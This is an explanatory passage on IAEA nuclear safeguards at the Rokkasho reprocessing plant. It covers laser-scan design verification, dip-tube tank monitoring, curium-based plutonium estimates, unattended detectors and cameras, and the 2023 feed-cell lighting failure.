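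To check for changes, an inspector scans the room again. The software calculates how far each surface has moved since the reference scan and colors red any change larger than a threshold the inspector sets. The inspector then investigates the marked areas. The second scan can be taken from a different position, and even with a different model of scanner. Jung and colleagues report millimeter accuracy from a few minutes of scanning.

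The first comparison, with the drawings, is essential. If an undeclared pipe is already there when the inspector makes the reference model, the pipe becomes part of the model and no later scan will mark it as a change.

Contamination was a more practical limit. In 2010 Johnson and Ehinger wrote that inspectors still needed a version of the scanner they could take back into areas that had become contaminated. Without one, inspectors had a precise record of those cells but no second scan to compare it with. In some places a scanner can work through the window of an enclosure, as a photograph in the IAEA's guide shows, but cells that nobody can enter or see into remain a problem.

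The IAEA also had only three scanners in 2009, all of an older type, and kept one permanently at Rokkasho. Durst and colleagues put the price of a new one at about $200,000, a small fraction of the plant's cost. As many as 10 of the roughly 40 inspectors trained to use the scanners had already left the agency.

Laser scanning has since become established at Onkalo, the underground disposal facility for spent fuel in Finland. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart et al., 2025) describes its use there since 2014. Inspectors scan each section of tunnel after excavation, add the scan to the reference model, and later use a mobile scanner to look for changes. This is close to what the IAEA wanted at Rokkasho, but conditions at Onkalo are easier because a mobile scanner can still travel through the tunnels.

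### Pipes that nobody can see

A laser stops at the first surface it meets, so it cannot find a pipe inside a wall or under a floor. Inspectors can use an endoscope, a small camera on a flexible tube, to find a branch in a pipe that they cannot otherwise reach. They can also use ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio pulses into the ground or concrete and picks up the reflections from hidden objects. Jung and colleagues give its range as up to 15 meters in dry material such as concrete or limestone, but sometimes less than 1 meter in wet clay.

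Other methods work better once a plant is running. A pipe carrying hot liquid may show up on an infrared camera, even through a wall, and a pipe carrying radioactive solution gives off gamma rays. Researchers were developing an instrument that combined the laser scanner with a gamma camera to look for such pipes. But at the time of the 2009 workshop, Durst and colleagues still listed detecting concealed equipment among the IAEA's unmet needs. They recommended spending $500,000 on the combined instrument and another $500,000 on better radar. By then, construction at Rokkasho was long past the stage when inspectors could inspect the work before the concrete was poured.

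### Sealed drawings and fixed contracts

Inspectors need detailed drawings for all these checks, but some drawings are sensitive. They may contain a supplier's trade secrets, or information that would help another country build its own reprocessing plant. The IAEA's staff come from many countries, so an operator has reason to worry about sending these drawings to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

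Ehinger and Johnson recommend keeping sensitive drawings at the plant, in a controlled area under the seals of both the IAEA and the state. The operator cannot swap or alter a drawing without breaking a seal, so an inspector can consult the same drawing that a predecessor used years earlier.

This protects the documents but makes them less convenient to use. Staff in Vienna cannot simply open the file when planning an inspection, whereas Durst and colleagues wanted inspectors to carry design information and earlier verification reports on a portable computer as they walked through a plant. Ehinger and Johnson advise keeping sensitive information to a minimum. When inspectors cannot check a sensitive feature directly, they can often verify it by observing tests or examining the equipment around it.

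The IAEA could not necessarily get an unsuitable feature changed, because of JNFL's contracts. Johnson told Cohen that the French design, similar to the La Hague plant's, was "pretty much cast in stone". Ehinger and Johnson do not give the contracts' terms, but JNFL had probably ordered a proven design, so any change would have meant renegotiating what its suppliers had agreed to deliver, and perhaps the price, schedule and guarantees as well. Moving one tank can also mean moving the pipes and shielding around it.

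JNFL did remove the sheaths from the input tank, but by then the IAEA could point to a specific fault that made the readings wrong. Reopening a contract is harder to justify for something that would only make an inspector's work easier, such as a permanent calibration system or a way to see inside a cell remotely. Ehinger and Johnson recommend both for future plants.

JNFL is also building J-MOX, a plant next door that will turn Rokkasho's MOX powder into reactor fuel. The IAEA first drafted its safeguards approach for J-MOX in 2006, four years before construction began. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes video meetings held every two weeks since 2023, in which JNFL leads IAEA staff on virtual tours of a three-dimensional model of the plant. JNFL and the IAEA can then agree on where to put an instrument before the room is built.

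## Monitoring solutions in the tanks

Once Rokkasho starts processing spent fuel, inspectors can no longer see the liquid that contains the plutonium. They track it with the Solution Measurement and Monitoring System, which consists of gauges on more than 90 tanks and other vessels and software that turns the readings into a record of activity in each vessel. Inspectors at Karlsruhe had done this with pen recorders and notebooks. Satoh, Yamanaka and colleagues report in *Development and Installation of Solution Measurement and Monitoring System (SMMS) at TRP* that Tokai got a forerunner of the Rokkasho system in 1999, four years after the IAEA proposed it.

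### How dip tubes measure a liquid

An electronic gauge inside a tank would be very hard to repair because nobody can enter the cell. With dip tubes, only plain metal tubes go into the tank, and the gauges stay in a room where people can work. The air has to match the pressure of the surrounding liquid to bubble out at the bottom of a tube, so its pressure shows the liquid's pressure at that depth.

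*Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes a system of this kind that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) ran at the Tokai site for more than 15 years. Of its three tubes, the longest ends near the bottom of the tank and another ends somewhat higher in the liquid. The shortest ends above the liquid and measures the air pressure there. Each submerged tube releases about one bubble a second.

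The two submerged tubes give the density. The pressure at the lower end is higher because of the extra layer of liquid above it, so the difference between the two pressures shows how heavy that layer is:

density = pressure difference ÷ (gravity × vertical distance between the tube ends)

The longest tube then gives the level. Subtracting the air pressure above the liquid leaves the hydrostatic pressure, which comes from the liquid alone:

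level = hydrostatic pressure ÷ (density × gravity)

Finally, the tank's calibration equation converts the level into a volume.

Suppose the tube ends are 0.25 meters apart and the pressure difference is 3,430 pascals. With gravity at 9.81 meters per second squared, the solution's density is about 1,400 kg per cubic meter, or 1.4 times that of water. If the hydrostatic pressure is 27,470 pascals, the solution stands 27,470 ÷ (1,400 × 9.81) = 2.0 meters above the end of the longest tube. If the calibration equation gives 2,000 liters for that level, the tank contains 2,800 kg of solution.

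When the liquid drops below the end of the higher tube, the system can no longer measure its density. The Tokai software detects this because the two pressure differences become equal, and it keeps using the last density it stored.

### How small errors become grams of plutonium

To measure volume to within 0.1% or 0.2%, JAEA had to measure pressure to within about 2 pascals, the pressure of a layer of water 0.2 millimeters deep. Several ordinary effects are larger than that. The Tokai gauges stand about 11 meters above the tank, and the weight of the air in the tubes makes them read about 0.13% low unless corrected. The tank is about 16°C warmer in use than during calibration, so it expands, which makes the volume appear about 0.08% too small. Bubbles need slightly more pressure to form in plutonium solution than in the water used for calibration, which makes the volume appear about 0.05%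 too large.

Even the distance between the tube ends is hard to measure accurately enough. JAEA determined it by filling the tank with water of known density and reading the pressure difference. That difference was only about 2,000 pascals, so an error of 2 pascals is 0.1%. In Hosoma's rough estimate, this step accounts for three-quarters of the total uncertainty in volume. Refilling the tank with pure water is difficult once it has held plutonium, so any error in the distance affects all later measurements in the same direction.

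The gauges also need regular care. JAEA keeps them in a temperature-controlled water bath, resets their zero point automatically and checks them against known weights once or twice a month. The tubes sometimes become half-clogged even though the air is humidified to prevent it. With this care, JAEA kept the random error in volume below 0.15% and the systematic error, which pushes every reading the same way, below 0.1%. Both were half the internationally accepted target values. The formula for converting pressure into level seems to be less of a problem, since experiments in *Practical Issues Relating to Tank Volume Determination* showed that the simplest one was adequate.

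Ehinger and Johnson report that the best instruments at Rokkasho achieved a volume uncertainty of ±0.05% during commissioning. The amount of plutonium this represents depends on the volume and concentration of the solution in the tank. If a tank contains 2,000 liters of dissolved fuel with 2.5 grams of plutonium per liter, an error of 0.05% is 1 liter, or 2.5 grams of plutonium. A much smaller tank might contain 300 liters of purified solution at 200 grams per liter. The same percentage error is then only 0.15 liters, but that volume contains 30 grams of plutonium.

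Either amount is much smaller than 8 kg. But at Rokkasho's full throughput, a constant error of 0.05% would add up to 4 kg a year. A constant error of 0.1%, the limit that JAEA demonstrated over many years of use, would add up to 8 kg a year.

### Two tiers of instruments

The IAEA put its own high-accuracy gauges on only the 12 most important vessels. It controls these gauges and can authenticate their data. On the input and output accountability tanks, additional sensors check the flow of air into the dip tubes, because a change in flow could distort the pressure readings. Another gauge measures the pressure in the space above the liquid in the plutonium evaporator.

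For about 80 other vessels, the inspectors rely on JNFL's sensors. These are mostly industrial pressure gauges, along with temperature sensors and some neutron detectors on the extraction equipment. The electrical signal from each sensor is split, and one copy goes to the inspectors' cabinet in the same building and then to their central computer. A faulty sensor therefore sends the same wrong reading to both JNFL and the inspectors, and the IAEA needs other ways to check that the signals are genuine.

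The IAEA's measurements in the 12 key vessels also depend partly on the operator. *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014) explains that the IAEA's gauges are connected to the operator's dip tubes. Comparing two gauges on the same tube can reveal a fault in one of the gauges but not in the tube. The sheaths that trapped air in the input accountability tank would have given any gauge the same false pressure, regardless of its accuracy or owner.

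The 2014 upgrade replaced the equipment that collects data from the 12 key vessels and updated the software in the IAEA's local cabinets. The main aim was redundancy, so that data collection could continue if one component failed. Inspectors cannot go back and measure a transfer that took place while the recorder was down. The new software also lets inspectors calibrate the gauges in place with a portable device. The plant had still not entered commercial service, so the IAEA was already renewing equipment that had never monitored commercial operation.

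### Turning readings into transfers

The Tokai system records a set of readings from each tank once a minute. At that rate, 92 vessels would produce about 48 million sets a year, far more than inspectors could look through, so the software has to find the few that need attention.

The analysis first divides the readings into events. A steady rise in level means the tank is filling, a steady fall means it is emptying, and a flat line means it is idle. *Tank Monitoring Evaluation Systems* (Howell, Binner and colleagues, 2009) describes software for IAEA inspectors that identifies small changes first and then groups them into the events that most likely explain them. For instance, a short dip after a period of stirring might be the operator taking a sample.

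The Rokkasho software then compares each event with a reference signature, the pattern the tank normally follows. Suppose a tank usually fills in two hours, holds steady for four and empties in one. If the level drops for ten minutes in the middle of the steady period, the pattern no longer matches and the software raises an alarm. Ehinger and Johnson concluded from Tokai that pattern recognition is useful only if operators follow standard procedures.

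The software also compares the volume one tank sends with the volume the next one receives. For example, if tank A falls from 1,000 to 400 liters and tank B rises from 200 to 794, A has sent 600 liters and B has received 594, a difference of 6 liters. If earlier transfers between these tanks nearly always agreed to within 2 liters, the software flags this one for an inspector.

The mismatch is more serious in purified solution than in dissolved fuel. At the concentrations assumed above, 6 liters of purified solution contain 1.2 kg of plutonium, while 6 liters of dissolved fuel contain 15 grams.

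Matching is easiest when a tank fills, waits and empties in separate steps. Some equipment, such as the extractors and evaporators, runs continuously. *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities* (Suzuki and Burr, 2009) notes that designers usually place buffer tanks, which work in batches, between these units. But a tank that feeds a continuous unit may be emptying while it fills. Its change in level then shows only the difference between the two flows, so the software has to estimate how much arrived.

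### Innocent causes of a mismatch

The 6 missing liters may never have left the process. They may have stayed in the pipe between the tanks, in which case tank B could receive them with the next batch. Other ordinary events also change the readings, and an inspector has to tell them apart from a removal:

| Cause | Volume reading | Density reading | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes solution | Falls | Stays the same | No declared operation explains it |
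| Evaporation | Falls slowly | Rises slowly | The rate is typical of that tank |
| Warming | Rises slightly | Falls slightly | The mass stays the same |
| Stirring | Slightly too low | Slightly too high | The effect ends when stirring stops |
| Gauge drift | Can move either way | Can move either way | A check against a known pressure |
| Solution left in a pipe | Receiving tank gains too little | Stays the same | It may arrive with the next batch |

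Density is the main clue for telling evaporation from removal. Evaporation takes away mostly water and leaves the plutonium behind, so the remaining solution gets denser. Draining off solution removes the water and plutonium together, so the density does not change. JAEA's *Continuous Monitoring of Nuclear Material* describes a test of this idea in which researchers added simulated removals to real tank data from Tokai and the American Savannah River Site. They could accurately calculate how much liquid had been removed by analyzing level and density together and allowing for evaporation.

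The margin is small, though. If 4 liters of water evaporate from 1,000 liters of solution with a density of 1,400 kg per cubic meter, the density rises by about 1.6 kg per cubic meter. With tube ends 0.25 meters apart, the pressure difference rises by only about 4 pascals. Hosoma found that slow stirring alone shifted this reading by about 5 pascals at Tokai. The solution there needs almost constant stirring to disperse the hydrogen that its radiation produces, so operators have to pause the stirring briefly to get a good measurement.

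Slow removals are even harder to detect. The Tokai tanks normally lose about 0.1 liters or more a day to evaporation, and a temperature change of 0.6°C can change the volume reading by a similar amount. At 200 grams of plutonium per liter, 0.1 liters of solution contains 20 grams, which is close to the 22 grams a day that would add up to 8 kg in a year.

Calculating the mass of the solution helps with some of these problems. Liquid expands as it warms but does not get heavier, and Hosoma found that stirring also had almost no effect on the mass reading. Evaporation does reduce the mass, so inspectors still need the density to tell when it has occurred.

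### Sudden and gradual losses

While Rokkasho was under construction, researchers began to study how much solution monitoring could detect. *Solution monitoring* (1997) describes work with a Los Alamos computer simulation of the plant, first with 3 tanks and then with a more realistic set of 15. The researchers tested separately for losses of volume and mass, both while a tank was waiting and during transfers.

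They also proposed a way to reduce systematic error. Suppose 20 transfers are known to have lost nothing, but the measured volume received in tank B is always 2 liters less than the measured volume sent from tank A. The difference must come from the tanks' calibrations, so the software can add 2 liters to tank B's figure for later transfers. The researchers concluded that monitoring would definitely improve the detection of abrupt losses and could improve the detection of protracted ones. The benefit shrinks if the amount of liquid left in the pipes varies widely between transfers.

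The correction is reliable only if no one was diverting solution during those first 20 transfers. If someone was already removing 2 liters each time, the software would treat the theft as a calibration error and keep correcting for it. Test runs without plutonium would be a safer source of data, provided the tanks and gauges behaved the same way later.

Suzuki and Burr reached a similar result for an operator who removes solution and falsifies the readings to hide it. They simulated four tanks in a row and assumed that only the first and last had instruments the IAEA could trust. A large, sudden removal showed up clearly at the last tank. A small removal repeated over 30 batches in a year was hard to distinguish from systematic error.

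Systematic errors add up over many transfers, while random errors partly cancel. If each of 30 transfers has a random error of about 1 liter, the total error is typically about 5.5 liters. If a calibration error makes each transfer appear 1 liter short, the total apparent loss is 30 liters, the same as if someone had removed 1 liter from each transfer. More readings reduce the random error, but they cannot distinguish theft from bad calibration.

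OTA had found it very difficult to say how much measures of this kind add to accountancy. Seventeen years later, Burr, DeMuth and colleagues (2012), in *Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards*, wrote that nobody had yet developed a good quantitative measure of it. They offered a simple formula for cases where the two methods are independent. A loss escapes only if both methods miss it, so

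combined chance of detection = 1 − (chance accountancy misses it × chance monitoring misses it)

If accountancy has a 40% chance of detecting a particular loss and monitoring independently has a 50% chance, both miss it 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, so the combined chance of detection is 70%. But the two methods often use the same tank measurements, so one bad calibration can hide a loss from both. Burr and colleagues recognized this problem and were still working on methods to handle it.

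They described three diversions that would be difficult to detect with accountancy alone but were fairly easy to detect with the combination. In one, an operator deliberately runs the dissolver badly, so that some fuel stays undissolved and leaves the plant with the empty pieces of metal tube. The resulting solution is slightly less dense than it should be. In a plant processing 53 kg of plutonium a day, losing 8 kg this way over 90 days means leaving about one part in 600 undissolved. To notice it, inspectors would need to measure density to better than 0.04%.

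That requirement is hard to meet. At Tokai, the density measured in the tank typically agreed with the laboratory measurement to within 0.002 grams per cubic centimeter, or about 0.14%. Averaging many batches would reduce the random part of this error but not any bias.

False alarms were also an unresolved problem. If the software makes 1,000 comparisons a day and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, inspectors can expect an average of one a day. Widening the limits reduces the number of alarms but lets larger removals go unnoticed. Burr and colleagues wrote that no full system yet accounted for the large number of tests, so they could not give a false-alarm rate for the combined method.

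Most of this evidence comes from simulations. Old Barnwell records that included deliberate diversions were less useful than Burr and colleagues had expected because of problems with the data. The case that tank monitoring can detect sudden losses is fairly strong because several studies agree and the mechanism is simple. There is much less reason to rely on it to catch someone who takes a little every day.

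### Measuring the plutonium itself

The density of a solution depends on its plutonium, uranium and acid content and on its temperature, so two tanks can have identical volume and density readings but hold very different amounts of plutonium.

Someone could exploit this by replacing the solution they take. Suzuki and Burr simulated a diversion in which nitric acid replaced the missing solution. The volume looked normal, but the density fell. A more careful thief might use a uranium solution of the same density, and then neither reading would change. Gauges on other tanks might show where the uranium came from, but only a plutonium measurement could show directly that the plutonium was gone.

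At present, measuring the plutonium concentration usually means taking a sample. At Tokai, the operator circulates the solution for at least half an hour to mix it, then draws off a few tens of cubic centimeters for the laboratory. The solution expands by about 0.07% per °C, so if the laboratory reports the concentration for a temperature 6°C above or below the tank's, the plutonium figure is off by about 0.42% until someone corrects it.

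To find the amount transferred, the operator must also subtract what was left in the tank from the previous batch. This remainder can contain a few hundred grams of plutonium.

The laboratory also measures the sample's density. If its result differs from the tank's density after the temperature correction, the sample may be bad or a gauge may be wrong. The operator then has to leave the solution untouched until the cause is found. Hosoma reports that this happened once at Tokai.

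Continuous plutonium measurement would provide much of the information missing between samples. American laboratories working with Burr were developing several instruments for this, including one that analyzes the light a solution absorbs and scatters. In Japan, JAEA and JNFL designed a neutron detector for newly purified solution. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release several neutrons at almost the same moment, so counting the neutrons that reach the detector together gives an estimate of the amount of plutonium.

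This is harder earlier in the process, where fission products give off intense gamma rays and curium produces many neutrons of its own. JAEA began studying the problem in Japanese fiscal year 2015, according to *Feasibility study of Pu monitoring technology for Pu solution with FP* (2016). Its researchers placed detectors inside and outside the concrete cell of a tank of highly radioactive liquid waste at Tokai. In *Feasibility Study Result of Advanced Solution Measurement and Monitoring Technology*, Sekine, Lafleur and colleagues concluded that combining gamma and neutron measurements could possibly track changes in the amount of plutonium. Inspectors would still need samples to know how much plutonium such a tank contained.

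## Unattended radiation detectors and cameras

The plutonium is solid when it enters and leaves the plant, so pressure gauges cannot track it. It arrives in fuel assemblies and leaves as oxide powder in canisters, with small amounts in the waste. Inspectors track it at these points with radiation detectors and cameras. They need both because cameras record movement but not radiation, as the IAEA Bulletin (2016) explains, and radiation detectors cannot read the number on a canister.

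### Fuel receipt

A cask of spent fuel goes underwater into one of two unloading pits. A machine lifts out the assemblies one at a time and moves them through a narrow canal to a temporary pit. An underwater cart then takes each one to a storage pool. Up to 1,000 assemblies could arrive this way in 90 days, according to *Integrated Monitoring and Reviewing Systems for the Rokkasho Spent Fuel Receipt* (Yokota, Ishikawa and colleagues, 1998).

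The canals are a good place to count fuel assemblies because every assembly has to pass through one. Each canal has four detector units in watertight tubes, two on each side, and each unit contains a gamma detector and a neutron detector. Spent fuel gives off both gamma rays and neutrons. Ehinger and Johnson note that used channel boxes and poison rods, metal parts that become radioactive in the reactor, give off gamma rays but no neutrons. Inspectors can therefore tell a shipment of these parts from a shipment of fuel.

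The order of the signals shows the direction of travel. Suppose two units stand half a meter apart and an assembly moves past them at 5 centimeters a second. The signal peaks at the first unit, then at the second ten seconds later. If the peaks come in the opposite order, the assembly is going back toward the unloading pit.

A strong signal also triggers a video recorder connected to an underwater camera in the canal, which then records five frames a second instead of one every three minutes. Inspectors use six underwater cameras in all to confirm that casks leave empty and that nobody has shielded the detectors. Another 12 cameras cover the storage pools, with two viewing each area from opposite sides.

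Software then compares the radiation data, the video and JNFL's declarations. It marks a transfer as reconciled only if the times agree within a set margin and the measured direction matches the declared one. If JNFL declares 12 transfers and the detectors record 13, the inspector can go straight to the video of the extra one.

These checks establish how many assemblies arrived and that they stayed in the pools. They also reveal gross defects, meaning items with all or most of their fuel missing. They do not measure plutonium, and they would probably not reveal that someone had removed a few rods from an assembly.

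### Shearing

Each assembly moves from the pool into one of two feed cells, where a crane tips it from vertical to horizontal and loads it into the shear. This is the last chance to read the assembly's identity number.

Four units in the cell walls record its passage. Each contains a camera, a neutron detector and an ionization chamber, which measures gamma radiation. The IAEA's 2019 guide shows such a unit as a cylinder that fits through the shielding wall. Technicians can service it from outside, and it receives less radiation than equipment inside the cell. Each line also has one radiation-resistant camera inside the cell, facing the shear.

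Together these instruments can confirm that an assembly entered the shear and did not come back out. The evidence of its identity is weaker. When Ehinger and Johnson described the system in 2009, inspectors read the assemblies' identification numbers from unauthenticated pictures from JNFL's own cameras.

### Counting curium to find plutonium

A little fuel always remains undissolved in the hulls and end pieces. Reilly's *The Measurement of Leached Hulls* puts this residue at 0.1% to 1.0% of the original fuel. If that range holds at Rokkasho, the hulls would contain 8 to 80 kg of plutonium a year at full throughput, or one to ten significant quantities.

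*Application of curium measurements for safeguarding at reprocessing plants* explains that radiation from fission products and curium obscures plutonium's radiation in a drum of hulls. The same happens in the early process tanks. Curium is another heavy element that forms in reactor fuel. One of its isotopes, curium-244, emits so many neutrons that even a trace dominates the neutron count.

Inspectors therefore measure the curium and calculate the plutonium from it:

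plutonium in the drum = curium-244 in the drum × (plutonium ÷ curium-244 in the dissolved fuel)

The on-site laboratory measures the ratio of plutonium to curium-244 in samples of the dissolved fuel. Suppose it finds 300 grams of plutonium for every gram of curium-244. If a drum's neutron count corresponds to 0.1 grams of curium-244, the drum should contain 30 grams of plutonium.

This works only if the fuel left in the hulls has the same plutonium-to-curium ratio as the fuel that dissolved. Ehinger and Johnson report that specialists at Tokai were still debating whether it does. The ratios could differ because curium forms through a long series of neutron captures, so its share rises steeply the longer and harder the fuel is used. The ends of a fuel rod get fewer neutrons than the middle and contain less curium for each gram of plutonium. According to the IAEA's guide, fuel in the end pieces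 may not dissolve completely. If a drum contains mostly fuel from the rod ends, its true ratio might be 600 to 1 instead of 300 to 1. The system would then report 30 grams of plutonium when the drum actually held 60.

In *The use of curium neutrons to verify plutonium in spent fuel*, researchers at Tokai and Los Alamos looked for a better way to find the ratio. They evaluated a method that sorts neutrons by whether they arrive singly, in pairs or in threes, because plutonium and curium produce different proportions of each. But their proposed procedure for finding the ratio still used the dissolver solution, so it would not settle the question about the hulls.

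At Rokkasho, three neutron counters on each of two lines measure the drums, and more camera and detector units track the drums to storage. JNFL measures the hulls separately with an active method, sending neutrons into the material and recording the response. This method should depend much less on the curium ratio, so a persistent disagreement between the two results could reveal that the ratio is wrong.

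Even so, Ehinger and Johnson call the inspectors' measurement only semi-quantitative. That matters for the slow diversion Burr and colleagues described, in which an operator deliberately leaves about 0.17% of the fuel undissolved. This amount is well within the range Reilly gives for ordinary residue, so inspectors would have to know how much residue this dissolver normally leaves to notice the increase.

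### Vitrified and low-activity waste

The plant turns its most radioactive liquid waste into glass in steel canisters. Once inspectors have verified a canister, safeguards on it end because recovering the plutonium would be impractical. The inspectors therefore have to confirm how much plutonium the canister contains and that its contents are glass.

Three fission chambers count the curium neutrons. Two contain uranium-235, which responds mainly to slow neutrons, and one contains uranium-238, which responds to fast ones. Water slows neutrons, so an unusually high share of slow neutrons would suggest that the canister contains liquid. The chambers' positions also let inspectors check that the canister is full. Cameras and ionization chambers along the route guard against someone sending the same canister through twice and keeping another back.

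The chemical process sends most of the curium into the waste and most of the plutonium into the product, so the curium ratio for dissolved fuel no longer applies and the laboratory has to determine a new one. If plutonium entered the waste after the laboratory took its sample, the neutron count would barely change and the calculated amount of plutonium would be too low.

For crates of low-activity waste, JNFL supplies the ratios based on the building the waste came from. JNFL and the inspectors established these ratios during the plant's test runs with spent fuel. Waste from the powder stage contains no fission products, so inspectors can measure its plutonium more directly. An inspector must be present for this check, which uses a gamma detector on a trolley to measure selected drums for about 15 minutes each. The expected detection limit is less than 1 gram of plutonium.

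### The powder line

The plant makes its MOX powder in glove boxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves. Powder can settle on surfaces or build up in equipment, so weighing what goes in and comes out does not show where all of it is.

The inspectors' answer is a network of 142 neutron detectors on the outside of the boxes. Each is a tube of helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons and produces an electrical pulse. A detector also picks up neutrons from neighboring boxes, so the software has to work out how much comes from each. Here is a simplified case with two boxes and invented numbers. Each detector registers 10 counts a second for every kilogram of plutonium in its own box and 2 for every kilogram in the other:

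10a + 2b = 34 (first detector)

2a + 10b = 26 (second detector)

Only a = 3 and b = 2 work, so the first box contains 3 kg and the second 2 kg. The real calculation also uses the composition of the solution fed into the line, because different plutonium isotopes emit different numbers of neutrons. During the plant's test runs, staff calibrated the system by putting known amounts of plutonium into the glove boxes.

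Inspectors can use the results to follow powder along the line, check the stock at any time and confirm once a year that JNFL has cleaned out the boxes. But the IAEA's guide says that JNFL also uses this system to prepare its declarations. If the calibration is wrong, the declaration and the check on it may be wrong by the same amount.

From the line, powder passes through a temporary store, where 18 more helium-3 detectors on each of two lines measure how many containers are present and how much plutonium they hold. JNFL then packs it into product canisters, each holding three cans. A shielded station weighs each canister before and after filling and measures the contents:

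| Instrument | What it measures | What it could miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Load cell (an electronic scale) | Weight, with an accuracy better than 0.042% | Other powder of the same weight |
| Neutron coincidence counter | Amount of plutonium, using JNFL's figures for its isotopes | An error in those figures |
| Three gamma detectors, one for each can | Proportions of the plutonium isotopes | A shortage of powder with the right composition |
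| Camera | The canister's number | A change in the contents |

If a full canister weighs 40 kg, an error of 0.042% is about 17 grams of powder. That much powder contains roughly 7 grams of plutonium, since it also includes uranium and oxygen. The scale is very good at revealing missing powder, but it would not reveal that someone had replaced MOX with the same weight of uranium oxide.

The coincidence counter would reveal that substitution because uranium emits very few neutrons in groups. It has two rings of helium-3 tubes, surrounded by different amounts of material that slows neutrons. The software compares the two rings' counts to correct for moisture in the powder, which would otherwise distort the result.

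### Two systems in the store

After it is measured, a canister has to reach the vault without anyone opening or swapping it. Neutron counters along the corridors record it passing, and eight cameras on the two routes follow the transfer carts.

In the vault, the IAEA applies dual containment and surveillance, which pairs two systems, as LASCAR recommended. The first system consists of two cameras over the storage pits. The second consists of neutron detectors at the entrance hatch, the unloading position and the personnel door; a metal seal on the back door; and a camera that reads the number of each arriving canister.

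Suppose the cameras and the neutron detectors each have a one-in-50 chance of failing at some point during a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail during the year is one in 2,500, and the chance that they fail at the same moment is smaller still. But a power cut could stop both at once. The metal seal would still show whether someone had opened the back door, but not whether anyone had used the hatch.

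The uranium store has a similar arrangement. Four cameras cover the route to the storage bays, and once a bay is full, inspectors block and seal the rail that its transfer machine runs on.

### Two hours without light

On January 28, 2023, one of the feed cells next to the shear went completely dark for about two hours. JNFL had switched off part of the building's lighting for an electrical inspection and had told the IAEA that some lamps in the cell would stay on.

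The cell's lighting failed in August 2014, when lightning caused a blackout, and again the next month, when electrical work caused another. The IAEA then asked for lighting that would stay on during a power failure. A test showed that one lamp on the cell's east wall gave the cameras enough light. In January 2018, JNFL finished moving three of the cell's 11 lamps to a power supply backed by a generator.

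By then, one of the three backup lamps had already burned out. The others failed in 2018 and 2021, according to *Evaluation of the Resubmitted Report on the Total Loss of Lighting at JNFL's Reprocessing Plant* (Nuclear Regulation Authority secretariat, 2024). Maintenance staff knew the bulbs had failed but did not replace them because the manufacturer had stopped making them, JNFL had only 13 spares for 106 lamps, and the other eight lamps gave enough light for maintenance work. The department responsible for safeguards did not know that its backup lamps had failed. When the electricians switched off the other eight, no lamps were left on.

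Two Japanese inspectors reviewed the pictures on January 30 and missed the problem, according to *Total Loss of Lighting in Fuel Feed Cell A and the Delay in Reporting It* (Nuclear Material Control Center, 2023). One inspector noticed that most cells were dark and told the lead inspector. JNFL's notice had said that both feed cells would stay partly lit. The lead inspector saw two lit pictures on a screen showing many cameras and took them to be one from each cell, but each cell had two cameras and both pictures came from the same cell. The screen identified cameras only by serial number, so checking would have meant comparing the numbers with a separate plan. It was a busy day, and the lead inspector relied on experience.

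The IAEA found the gap and wrote to JNFL on February 9, warning that it might have to verify the fuel in the storage pool again, as it had after the 2014 blackout. The pool was affected because fuel leaves it through the feed cells, and inspectors had no pictures of this exit for two hours. JNFL's crane records showed that no fuel had moved, but they came from the operator itself. The wall units also contain radiation detectors, which work in the dark, but the Center's report does not mention their data.

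JNFL replaced the three bulbs that month and planned to install LED lamps. The Center added labeled pictures of the normal view to its review manual and now requires both inspectors to compare the recordings with JNFL's notices.

### Reviewing the pictures

Besides its 70 or so camera systems, Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems. Ehinger and Johnson cite the plant's remote location as a reason it relies so heavily on them. They think a plant within easy reach of Vienna could depend more on inspectors and less on expensive equipment.

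The cameras take still pictures, which need less battery power and are easier to analyze than film. But if 70 cameras each took a picture every three minutes, they would produce 33,600 pictures a day. Software can select those that show movement, but an inspector still has to decide whether the movement fits what JNFL declared.

The 2023 blackout supports Ehinger and Johnson's view that Rokkasho has too many cameras. The cameras recorded the darkness, but two people who looked at the pictures did not recognize what it meant. A simple automatic alarm for dark pictures from that cell would probably have been more reliable. Cameras are harder to replace where inspectors need to read a number or see something nobody anticipated. Ehinger and Johnson also considered well-trained inspectors in the plant more valuable than any of the equipment.

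The neighboring J-MOX plant will rely on this kind of equipment at least as much. Chew and colleagues describe plans for extensive unattended measurement and surveillance systems there.

### Repairs far from Vienna

Unattended equipment still needs people to maintain it. It is meant to reduce the time inspectors spend at the plant, and Johnson and Ehinger warn that heavy maintenance can defeat that purpose. The IAEA's guide gives 150 months as an example of a good average time between failures. If 120 systems each achieved that average, one would still fail about every five weeks.

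A detector or camera failure is urgent because inspectors may have to measure the material again, which is slow for a vault full of canisters and impossible for fuel that has already gone through the shear. JNFL's technicians cannot simply open a sealed IAEA cabinet and repair the equipment inside, because the IAEA would then have to consider whether they had changed anything else.

A detector that stops sending counts might have lost power, or there might be no plutonium nearby. The instruments therefore send state-of-health data, which help distinguish between the two by indicating whether an instrument is working properly or may have suffered a fault or tampering. These data are also much smaller than the full recordings, so the IAEA can send them to Vienna more easily.

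Ehinger and Johnson want these data to be detailed enough for a specialist in Vienna to diagnose a fault and guide an inspector at the plant through the repair. They also recommend using equipment made of exchangeable modules and keeping spares on site, so the inspector can replace a faulty part without waiting for a specialist to travel to northern Japan.

Some of the equipment at Rokkasho already reduces this work. The gamma detectors at the canister station use electric cooling, so nobody has to refill them with liquid nitrogen. At fuel receipt, duplicate electronics keep recording if one component fails.

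State-of-health data cover only the equipment that sends them. In January 2023, for example, the cameras in the feed cell were working, but three of JNFL's light bulbs had failed.

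## Sampling and the on-site laboratory

The gauges on Rokkasho's tanks show how much liquid each tank contains, but inspectors need a sample to find out how much of it is plutonium. A laboratory error distorts the plutonium accounts as much as a faulty gauge does.

Samples can also reveal misuse of the plant. Ehinger and Johnson want operators to declare how much neptunium, americium and curium their waste should contain, so that inspectors can check the declarations against samples. If the waste contained much less neptunium than JNFL had declared, for example, someone might be secretly separating neptunium.

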